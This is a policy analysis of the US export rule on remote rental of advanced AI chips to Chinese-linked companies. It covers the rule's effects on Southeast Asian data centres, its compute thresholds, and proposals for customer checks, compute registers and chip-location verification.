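Tencent expects the next versions of its models to take longer to train. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could scale back its long-term target for building data centres. Moonshot may be worse off. It expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to foreign data centres, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November report in The Business Times.

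That forecast is believable for a start-up. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, thinks Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba will cope best because they invested early in data centres at home. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from these rivals. Domestic chips will not fill the gap soon. Ho says that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is working at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

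Moonshot's sources may also have reason to stress the damage, since a dire forecast could help the company argue for an exception or government support. And less computing power does not necessarily mean proportionally worse models. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet Chinese models trail by only about six and a half months, and it gives distillation as one of the main reasons. If that is right, a Chinese developer that loses its foreign cluster could make up part of the difference by distilling more from American models.

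### Operators, lenders and governments

The rule threatens a business that data-centre owners in Southeast Asia had expected to grow much larger. In August the research firm DC Byte counted 31 planned data centres of at least 100 megawatts in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, compared with two in operation. Garcia Herrero estimates that more than 45% of capacity in Malaysia and Thailand has links to China. Kok and colleagues report that at least two of NVIDIA's server partners have suspended deliveries to customers in the region.

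Garcia Herrero expects Chinese-linked operators such as Bridge and DayOne to suffer most, because their main tenants now need licences. US private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators and are considering selling all of them, but buyers may now offer less. Southeast Asian banks are also exposed, having provided 31%, or about $15 billion, of the $48 billion in syndicated loans that data-centre projects in the region have raised since 2023. Garcia Herrero could identify only $3.6 billion of lending to projects that earn more than 80% of their revenue from Chinese customers, and she attributes the low figure to scarce data.

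The owners could lose less than these figures suggest. GPUs are scarce worldwide, so an operator that has to turn away a Chinese tenant may find another for the same machines, perhaps a US hyperscaler. Replacing a tenant would be harder for a building that does not have chips yet. Rental prices and the number of cancelled leases over the next few months should show how easily operators can find other customers.

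Host governments want the investment but also want to keep buying American chips. In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry tried to protect both by requiring permits for exports of US-origin AI chips. The permits help against smuggling but do not affect Chinese companies that rent chips in Johor, and this rental business is what Malaysia's data centres stand to lose.

Beijing calls the US rule "economic coercion". After Kratsios's accusations in July, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian objected to turning trade and technology into political weapons and said that China's AI progress came from its own efforts and from openness to others. But Beijing has also urged companies to use Chinese chips, and it withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, as Reuters reported on 5 November. Lau also expects Chinese companies to depend on domestic chips in the long run. Until those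 chips are good and plentiful enough, Beijing's policy of self-reliance gives developers more reason to rent abroad.

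## US export rules on remote access

Until November 2026, US export controls covered the movement of AI chips but not their rental. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires licences for large rentals. Its new rule restricts the supply of chips to data centres that will rent them to certain customers, but BIS still does not regulate remote access directly.

### Why renting was not an export

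US export law covers the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, which include goods, software and technical information. An export takes an item out of the United States, and a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes who uses the item, or what it is used for, within one foreign country.

Someone who rents a server receives none of these items. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to its regulations. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS similarly held that a company could let foreigners run a program on its American server without exporting the program, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence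 key or controlled technology.

BIS wrote the first opinion before training neural networks on GPUs became common. The opinion became far more important in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. BIS could then stop companies from shipping H100s to Beijing, but its opinions still allowed a Beijing company to rent 10,000 of them in Johor.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

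BIS first tried to limit rental through a much broader rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule, as it is known, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for favoured buyers. It put close allies in the first of three tiers, China and other countries under a US arms embargo in the third, and all other countries in the second. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, gives the quota for each second-tier country as 790 million TPP (total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in US export rules), or roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs.

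For some purchases, the buyer had to promise not to transfer the chips outside a list of approved countries. The promise also covered giving customers access through a cloud, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. For orders above 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the promise before the first shipment. A cloud company that rented those chips to a Chinese developer would have broken this promise to the US government, even though the chips had not moved.

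BIS never enforced the rule. After protests from industry and allied governments, it announced in May 2025 that it would replace the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rule, points out that companies were unsure in the meantime which parts of the old rule still applied.

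### H200 sales and lists of remote users

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell H200s to China, and AMD could sell its comparable MI325X there, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS carried this out on 15 January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still needed a licence, but BIS would now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal.

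Several conditions protect American buyers. For example, total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to US customers. Other conditions concern rental. The company that receives the chips must check its customers and keep prohibited ones from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also give BIS a list of remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there.

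These conditions made remote users part of licensing decisions, but only for chips going to China or Macau. A list of remote users submitted with an application is most useful when the buyer already has its customers, because a cloud company that rents by the hour cannot name customers who have not yet signed up.

BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties by 11 May, out of more than 3.4 million that NVIDIA and AMD had asked to sell. The figures come from a congressional report that the Associated Press described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. Far fewer chips may have reached China, because approval does not mean a sale was completed and NVIDIA had stopped shipping H200s there by November.

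### A bill in Congress and guidance in May

Congress has considered regulating remote access itself. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025, arguing that China could "access our tech through the cloud" because existing controls were physical. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (16 November 2026) described it only as having passed the House, so it appears to be waiting for the Senate.

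BIS issued its guidance on sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries on 31 May 2026. The January rule had already kept a presumption of denial for such sales.

The guidance did not cover rental. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could not buy a GB300 server without a licence for the sale, but it could rent the same server from a Malaysian company.

### What the November rule requires

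BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Following an executive order, the rule uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".

Its central provision is a new section 744.24 of the export regulations. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million TPP. The requirement applies whether the customer gets access directly or through another company, and whether it trains models or only runs them.

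The customers covered are those headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo, and those whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The group had 22 members in January 2025, including China, Russia, Iran, Cambodia and Lebanon. The rules therefore cover a Chinese company's London subsidiary but not a German carmaker's research team in Shanghai.

The rules are harder to apply to a start-up that moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore but keeps its Chinese owners. BIS expects data centres and exporters to look beyond a registered address for direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control. But the licence requirement depends on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so a start-up with many Chinese shareholders and no parent company might fall outside it.

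Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when someone ignores obvious signs or deliberately avoids finding out. A chip distributor therefore cannot protect itself by declining to ask a new data centre in Johor who its tenants will be.

The rule also applies after delivery. Suppose a Japanese provider buys 5,000 GPUs for a Japanese customer, loses that customer and rents the machines to a Chinese developer. BIS's authority covers items, so it regulates the rental by treating the change in the GPUs' use as an in-country transfer, even though they haven't moved. The provider then needs the licence, even if it had no part in the original export.

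The controls still apply when NVIDIA's chips are built into other companies' products. US rules often exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of American parts. Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption does not cover products containing these chips, so building them into a Taiwanese server does not remove the need for a licence.

The new section doesn't seem to cover data centres in the United States, because a chip that stays in the country isn't exported, and an "in-country transfer" is one that takes place within a foreign country. This could be a large gap, given King's estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies could rent from US clouds.

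BIS will decide licence applications case by case. It is stricter when Chinese companies want to own advanced chips abroad, and applies a presumption of refusal to their suppliers. The difference makes some sense, because a separate provider can cut off a tenant. Nobody yet knows how many licences BIS will grant.

### Existing rentals and recommendation systems

A data centre that was already providing more than the limit to covered companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. If it misses the deadline, it may "face future export restrictions", which could mean losing access to new American chips.

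Applying within the 90 days is not enough, so what happens to a provider may depend on how quickly BIS works. A provider that applies in December and has no answer by mid-February must choose between disconnecting a major customer and risking its own supply. Either choice could be very expensive for a neocloud that has borrowed against that customer's contract.

Commercial recommendation systems are exempt. These models choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network plays next. BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, which needs a lot of computing power to choose videos for TikTok's users.

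It will also be difficult to check what a tenant uses the chips for. The same GPUs can train a recommendation system and a language model on the same day, and a provider that rents out bare metal usually cannot see which is running. The provider could write the permitted use into the contract and demand a right to inspect, or it could accept the tenant's word. Power measurements might show that the tenant was training a model, but that model could be a recommendation system.

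### Twelve million TPP in chips

TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Its 16-bit speed is half as high, so multiplying it by 16 gives the same TPP. If the results for different bit lengths differ, the highest counts. The calculation ignores sparsity.

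| Hardware | TPP per GPU | GPUs at the limit | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | about 760 | 95 servers of eight |
| B200 in an ordinary server | 36,000 | about 333 | 42 servers of eight |
| GB200 rack | 40,000 | 300 | just over 4 racks |
| GB300 rack | 60,000 | 200 | just under 3 racks |

The GB300 has a high total processing performance (TPP) because NVIDIA improved its 4-bit speed far more than its speed at higher precisions. It performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second but only about 5,000 trillion 8-bit ones. A developer that trains with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers gets no more speed from a GB300 than from a GB200, but reaches the limit with a third fewer GPUs.

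At October's transacted price, 760 H100s would cost about $50,000 a day, or $18 million a year, which is an ordinary reserved contract for a well-funded start-up. Datasection's roughly 15,000 Blackwell GPUs, many of which Tencent reportedly used, would total at least 540 million TPP, or 45 times the limit of 12 million.

TPP measures how fast the chips can compute, regardless of how long they run. A tenant could use 700 H100s for five years without reaching the limit, while one that used 10,000 for a single day would reach thirteen times the limit, even though the first tenant would have done more than a hundred times as much computing. Thresholds in FLOP instead count the total computation, however quickly the developer does it.

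The two measures can still be compared over a fixed period. Chips with a combined 12 million TPP can perform 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second. Running for a year at 40% utilisation, they would complete about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the EU's threshold of 10^25. At the same utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years.

### Licences for five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers chips sent to these countries more likely than normal to be diverted, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. According to the Associated Press, Singapore's government confirmed in November that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere.

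Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files the required reports, which Stan describes as monthly. Amazon can therefore keep sending GPUs to its own data centre in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor needs a licence for the same GPUs even if all its customers are local. The exemption gives American clouds an advantage that has little to do with what each company knows about its tenants.

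The exemption does not cover remote access. An American cloud provider in Malaysia that wants to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company still needs a licence under section 744.24.

The following cases assume that the parties know the facts and that no other export restriction applies.

| Case | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A provider in Japan rents 500 H100s to a Chinese developer | No | 7.9 million TPP is below the limit |
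| The same provider rents 1,000 H100s to the developer's London subsidiary | Yes | 15.8 million TPP, and the parent is Chinese |
| It rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese social network that uses them only to recommend videos | No | Recommendation systems are exempt |
| A Malaysian cloud imports 100 H100s for local customers | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| A US cloud sends 100 H100s to its own site in Malaysia for local customers | No | US companies are exempt, subject to reports |

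Host governments have a reason to cooperate, because the Commerce Department intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and lists import restrictions and tighter chip controls among the possible penalties. Three days before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade ministry said the country would not let anyone use it to get around export controls.

### Is the limit too low?

Almost any data centre built for AI exceeds the limit of 760 H100s or three racks of GB300s. A cluster of 20,000 H100s is 26 times the limit. But only computing power supplied to covered companies counts towards the limit, so a provider can rent out an enormous data centre to European customers without needing a licence under section 744.24.

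The limit creates work even for providers that know of no Chinese customers. A provider has to find out who ultimately owns every large tenant to be sure it stays below 12 million TPP. It may also have to add up the computing power it supplies to separate Chinese customers. BIS describes computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. If the limit applies to the combined total, ten unrelated Chinese start-ups renting 80 H100s each would put a provider over it.

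An exception in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule supports the complaint that the new limit is low. It would have let companies outside the embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, more than twice the new limit, with little paperwork. The government's notice *New BIS License Type C75* described such quantities as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". The comparison is imperfect because the exception was for buyers the government trusted more.

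BIS justifies the November rule by citing the danger of computing power that can train or run advanced models. The limit fits that purpose better for running models than for training them. Three GB300 racks have plenty of memory for a model as large as Kimi K3 and could serve it to many users, but they could not train a leading model from scratch in a reasonable time.

One clear advantage of a low limit is that it makes large-scale avoidance impractical. If Chinese companies rent one million H100 equivalents abroad, as the Institute for Progress estimated, keeping them all below the limit would take more than 1,300 separate data centres. If the limit were ten times higher, about 130 would be enough.

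One determined developer would need far fewer. Twenty sites just below the limit would have about 15,000 H100s in total and could complete 10^26 FLOP in a little over six months if splitting the training across sites did not reduce efficiency. In practice it would, so the training would take longer.

The rule counts "linked data centers" together toward its limit, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data over a network as a single system. This definition fits a cloud company with several buildings, but it is less clear how the rule applies when twenty unrelated providers each rent out a small cluster and the tenant connects them with its own training software. No provider would know about the others, so it is hard to see which of them would have the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on both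 the limit and the method of adding up sites.

### Rentals before November

The rule's text also contains assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable" and says data-centre operators should now assess enforcement risk, among other things.

The operators' best defence is the two BIS opinions from 2009 and 2014. A provider that rented GPUs to a Chinese developer in 2025 could have read them and concluded that it needed no licence. Punishing that provider now would penalise conduct that BIS had told companies was outside its rules. The House had also passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that BIS did not already control it.

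The government also has an argument, because the opinions covered providing computing capacity, not supplying chips. A company may have broken rules already in force if it exported GPUs knowing that a Chinese company would really control them, or if it hid a Chinese buyer behind a rental contract. BIS describes the new control as a logical extension of those rules. The argument could justify cases against sham rentals, but it is a weak basis for treating every earlier rental as unlawful.

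The 90-day period suggests that BIS mainly wants to bring existing services under licence, since it would be strange to invite providers to apply for permission to continue something that had been illegal all along. However, a provider that applies has to describe its past business to the agency that might investigate it, so its lawyers may hesitate.

### The limits of what operators know

The licence requirement works only if someone in the supply chain knows, or should know, who will use the chips. An exporter often sells to a data centre that has no tenants yet. The provider may know only the company that signs the contract, as may have happened in Tencent's reported arrangement in Japan.

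BIS requires "robust due diligence" on customers, and its rules also cover indirect access. According to the Associated Press, overseas data centres that serve companies from the listed countries must identify their end users. A provider would find it hard to claim ignorance if it sold a third of its capacity to a three-month-old company and then saw all the logins come from Shenzhen.

The duty is much less effective when the tenant appears legitimate. A Singaporean company with real offices, local directors and other customers could rent 2,000 GPUs and sublet half of them to a Chinese developer. The provider could check the company's ownership, find nothing wrong and not know about the sublease. The Singaporean company would know, and it might need the licence itself if it transferred the use of the chips, but BIS would have to discover the sublease before it could enforce that requirement.

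Providers may also be overly cautious. Since BIS can infer knowledge from warning signs, a provider may turn away any customer with Chinese founders or engineers, especially in a shortage, when it can easily find another customer. That would reduce Chinese companies' access by more than the rule requires, and it would also hurt firms that have nothing to do with China's AI industry.

### Who wrote the rule

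BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stan they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

The announcement followed a public quarrel in which Treasury Secretary Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump left for Asia on the day BIS released the rule and expected to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping, on the trip.

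Companies must comply with the rule whoever wrote it, because BIS issued it under its own name. But authorship could affect how well the rule works. BIS staff must now use a text that their agency has publicly disowned to decide what counts as a linked data centre and which applications to approve. On the other hand, Treasury has long, relevant experience of making companies look for hidden owners, because it runs the US financial sanctions.

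### Lost sales and foreign chips

American companies could also lose business because of the rule. A provider in Malaysia that wants Chinese tenants might buy Chinese chips instead, which would give Huawei foreign customers and the income to improve its products. The US government has long wanted other countries to build on American technology, and BIS repeated that aim when it announced the rule.

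This is not an immediate danger, because Chinese chipmakers cannot meet demand at home. NVIDIA and AMD can also sell everything they make, so a GPU that does not go to Johor will go elsewhere. The argument becomes stronger if the shortage ends or Chinese production expands in a few years.

Another part of the rule makes that expansion harder. It gives factories outside China fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from certain designers is not a restricted AI chip. Chinese designers may therefore struggle more to have competitive chips made abroad. This would only slow them, because they could still use factories in China.

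Critics can also question the consistency of the administration's chip policy, because a supplier needs a licence to let Alibaba rent 760 H200s in Thailand, yet BIS approved the sale to Alibaba of 75,000 H200s and similar chips, about a hundred times as many. Once chips are in Alibaba's own data centres in China, no foreign provider can switch them off. The rental rule is mainly useful because it also covers Blackwell GPUs, which China could previously rent but cannot buy under the January policy.

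Bessent rejected calls for more restrictions on 20 November. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he told CNBC, "and the remote access has been curtailed." His claim about remote access was premature, because existing rentals could continue until February. The main evidence for it was that Tencent and others expected to lose computing power and some suppliers had already suspended deliveries.

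### What Congress could add

The Remote Access Security Act would still be useful alongside the November rule. BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, so the rule relies on treating a new tenant as a change in a chip's use. A law that covered remote access directly would not need that reading, and it could reach Chinese companies that rent GPUs inside the United States. It would also strengthen BIS's position if a provider challenged the rule in court.

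A law would also be harder to abandon than a rule. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months before a new administration announced that it would not enforce it. Trump could likewise decline to enforce the remote access rule if he decided that a trade agreement with China mattered more. But Lawler's bill would mainly give BIS wider powers, which a future administration could choose not to use.

The Associated Press reported that senators have also proposed one measure that would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China, and another that would push allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. Other proposals would track the location of chips.

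The annual defence bill is the most likely way for any of this to become law soon, because Congress passes one every year and members attach unrelated measures to it. As of 3 December, lawmakers were still weighing stricter chip controls for the bill and seeking Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). His support is uncertain after Bessent said the current restrictions were sufficient.

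## Customer checks, reporting and chip location

The November rule covers only customers with ties to certain countries. A government may also want to know about a very large training run by one of its own companies, or about an AI agent renting a few servers under a false name. In 2026, Dario Amodei and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies called for pacing the development of the most advanced models, which would also require knowing who is training them. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several ways to find out.

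| Measure | Who must act | Threshold | What it would reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's customer check | The provider | At first, the FLOP used to train GPT-4 | The largest customers and their owners | Proposed in 2023 |
| US customer-identification rule | US providers and their foreign resellers | None for identity; undecided for training reports | Foreign customers, and large training runs the provider knows of | Proposed in 2024, apparently never final |
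| EU AI Act | The developer | 10^25 FLOP | Which developers have trained large models | In force |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | 10^26 FLOP | Developers' safety plans and serious incidents | In force |
| Shared register | Providers and resellers | None set | One user's total across providers | An idea |
| Chip Security Act | Mainly chip exporters | Advanced chips sent abroad | Whether a chip has left its approved location | Before Congress |
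| Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill | Data-centre and cloud companies | 10 megawatts, or S$100 million in revenue | Outages and security incidents | Passed in October 2026 |

### A check borrowed from banking

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim set out a detailed scheme for customer checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. It would work like this:

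1. The provider converts each customer's GPU-hours into FLOP and keeps a running total.
2. It gets a warning when a customer reaches, for example, 50% and then 80% of the threshold.
3. Before the customer reaches the threshold, the provider identifies the company, its directors, and anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it. It checks the answers against official registers.
4. It also asks what the computing is for and, where relevant, who will sublet it.
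5. It reports customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government, for instance because nobody can explain where their money comes from.
6. It cuts off any customer that reaches the threshold without completing the check.

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a customer rents 20,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, the warnings would come after 73 and 117 days, and the customer would reach the threshold after 146. A provider that doesn't know the utilisation would have to assume full speed and finish the check within 58 days.

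The total rises just as fast when a customer is running a chatbot, so the scheme would also flag inference companies that train no models. This does little harm if those companies only face an identity check. It would do more harm if the provider reported all of them to the government, which is a good reason to limit reports to high-risk cases. The count also needs to restart on a set date, because a customer with 800 H100s would otherwise reach 10^26 FLOP after ten years of ordinary use.

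Banks have checked customers in this way for decades, and Egan and Heim draw discouraging lessons from that experience. US banks largely ignored their duty to report large transactions until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reports then rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid being reported. Compliance also cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022.

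Egan and Heim expected the burden on cloud companies to be much smaller, because in 2023 few providers other than Microsoft, Google and their peers could supply enough computing power to reach the threshold. Many more can now, but even a small provider could afford to investigate a customer whose contract is worth $19 million, roughly the price of a training run at 10^25 FLOP. Cost would become a serious objection only if the threshold fell so low that providers had to investigate people who rent a GPU for a few hours.

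Protecting customers' privacy is a harder problem. The scheme does not require the provider to read anyone's code or data, but the provider would hold the home addresses and identity numbers of its customers' owners. The ClusterMAX team found security faults at some neoclouds, so it would be risky to leave these details with them. A specialist company could verify the details instead and give the provider only the result.

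Egan and Heim also hoped that a new US rule requiring companies to disclose their owners to the Treasury would make front companies easier to expose. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the rule now does much less to help the government find them.

Strict checks in one country could drive customers to another. For banks, an intergovernmental body called the Financial Action Task Force sets common standards and publishes a list of countries whose safeguards are inadequate. Egan and Heim propose a similar body for computing power, backed by the threat of withholding US chips from countries that refuse to take part. The GPU shortage makes moving abroad difficult, because providers in lax countries also have few free GPUs. Moving would become easier if supply caught up with demand.

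A threshold based on large training runs would miss almost all AI agents, because an agent can run on a few GPUs. To stop an agent from renting GPUs, a provider would have to check every customer, however small.

### The US proposal of January 2024

BIS proposed something close to that in January 2024. The proposal would have required US companies that rent out computing, and their foreign resellers, to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, according to *Trade Compliance Flash*, an alert from the law firm Miller & Chevalier. It would also have let the Commerce Secretary ban or restrict service to particular foreign customers or whole countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

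The identity check had no minimum rental size because its original purpose was to stop hackers from using US machines to attack US targets. It would have applied even to a foreigner renting one ordinary web server. This would have made it useful against small-scale fraud and perhaps against AI agents, but expensive for providers with thousands of small customers, who expect a machine within minutes.

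Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". BIS left the technical definition of such a model for later. According to The National Law Review, providers would have had to report only the cases they knew about. A provider that rents out bare metal seldom knows what its customers are training, so unless it had to ask them, it might have had little to report.

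Neither duty is in force. Providers would have had a year to comply with a final rule, according to Mondaq, but BIS appears never to have issued one. The training reports depended on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked. But the identity check depends on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so his administration could still revive the check without reversing its own policy.

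Even a revived rule would not cover a Malaysian company that owns its GPUs and sells directly to customers, since it is neither a US provider nor a reseller for one. BIS avoided this gap in its November rule by regulating the chips, wherever their owner is based. Its January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China bars a cloud company that receives the chips from passing the weights of models trained on them to users it has not disclosed, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The 2024 proposal had no such condition.

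### Laws that put the duty on the developer

The laws now in force in Europe and California instead make the developer responsible for reporting. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, though the developer can contest this. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act calls the developer the "provider", which here does not mean a cloud company.

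California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that use more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a full safety framework. A new company that had raised enough money for a $192 million training run but had little revenue would have lighter duties. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and due to take effect in January 2027.

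None of these laws requires a cloud company to report a customer's training run. So when a developer rents its chips, the regulator has to know that the developer exists and then rely on the developer's own figure.

The provider's bills could help, but they leave the amount of computation uncertain. If a developer bought 10 million H100-hours, 40% utilisation would give 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, while 25% would give 0.9 × 10^25, which is below it. Only the developer has a reliable record of the actual utilisation.

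Experiments add more uncertainty because, as Egan and Heim note, developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the training itself. A customer billed for 28 million H100-hours, with the chips at 40% utilisation, could therefore have trained a model with anything from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Self-declaration still has some value. A large laboratory has employees who could expose a false figure, investors who want to know how it spends their money, and released models that outsiders can study. It also risks EU fines of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. None of this helps much with a little-known developer that trains a model and keeps it private.

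In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of very large clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 does not include the requirement. Restoring it would give the state a second source to compare with the developer's figure, at least for clusters in its jurisdiction. The EU would find it harder to get such a source, because its AI Act covers models on the European market even if they were trained on clusters outside the EU, such as in Johor.

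### Adding up one user's computing

Customer checks by separate providers do not show how much computing power a user rents in total. A shared register could show this if a public body ran it and providers had to contribute. Each provider would regularly report its large customers' GPU-hours by chip model and name each customer's ultimate owner. The body would convert the hours into FLOP, add them up for each owner, and question any owner whose total was unexpectedly high.

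In the earlier example of a run split among five providers, the register would show the full 10^26 FLOP even if the laboratory had signed through five subsidiaries, as long as each provider had correctly identified the laboratory as the parent.

Resellers would have to report what they buy as well as what they sell. If a neocloud rents 10,000 GPUs to a hyperscaler, and the hyperscaler rents them to a laboratory, the neocloud and the hyperscaler will both report the same 10,000. The register could list them twice, or attribute them to the hyperscaler, unless the reports showed that the two contracts covered the same chips.

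Egan and Heim suggest that providers could compare customers without a central list by using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing any others. But the method matches names or numbers exactly, so it would miss a customer who used a different subsidiary at each provider. The companies would first have to agree on an identifier for the ultimate owner, which is the information a front company tries to hide.

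Competition law might allow some sharing. US authorities have said that well-designed sharing of cyber threat information would be unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Egan and Heim find this encouraging. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because a list of large customers is much more useful to a competitor than a description of a cyberattack. If a public body collected the information instead, it would have to protect records that reveal every laboratory's expansion plans.

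A register would be least informative about the largest laboratories. At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 would perform 10^26 FLOP about every 40 hours, and roughly half of that computing power was for inference. Its total computing use alone would not show when it had started a major training run. For these companies, the register would also need to record the size of each cluster, and someone would still have to find out what each cluster was being used for.

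The register could reveal much more about unfamiliar companies. If a two-year-old firm with no products had 8,000 H100s spread over six providers, a regulator would have good reason to contact it. No government appears to have such a register. Exempting the smallest providers would spare them the cost but leave a gap, because together they have enough GPUs for some training runs at the EU's threshold. The register would also miss computing power that developers own, unless they had to report it.

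### Locating the chips

The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced it in 2025 with support from Democrats. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips going abroad (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

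The mechanism need not be part of the chip. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic audits at the approved site, certificates from US companies that keep control of their own chips, and location checks over a network. The Commerce Department could approve other methods.

In a network check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

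greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A chip farther away cannot answer that quickly. A slow answer proves much less, because a busy network can delay a chip that is where it should be. The server can reduce false alarms by repeating the test and using the fastest reply. The server cannot detect a thief who has copied the key out of the chip and answers from somewhere else.

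Developers have demonstrated such checks on H100s, according to a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank (Dorsey, 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*). But in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible".

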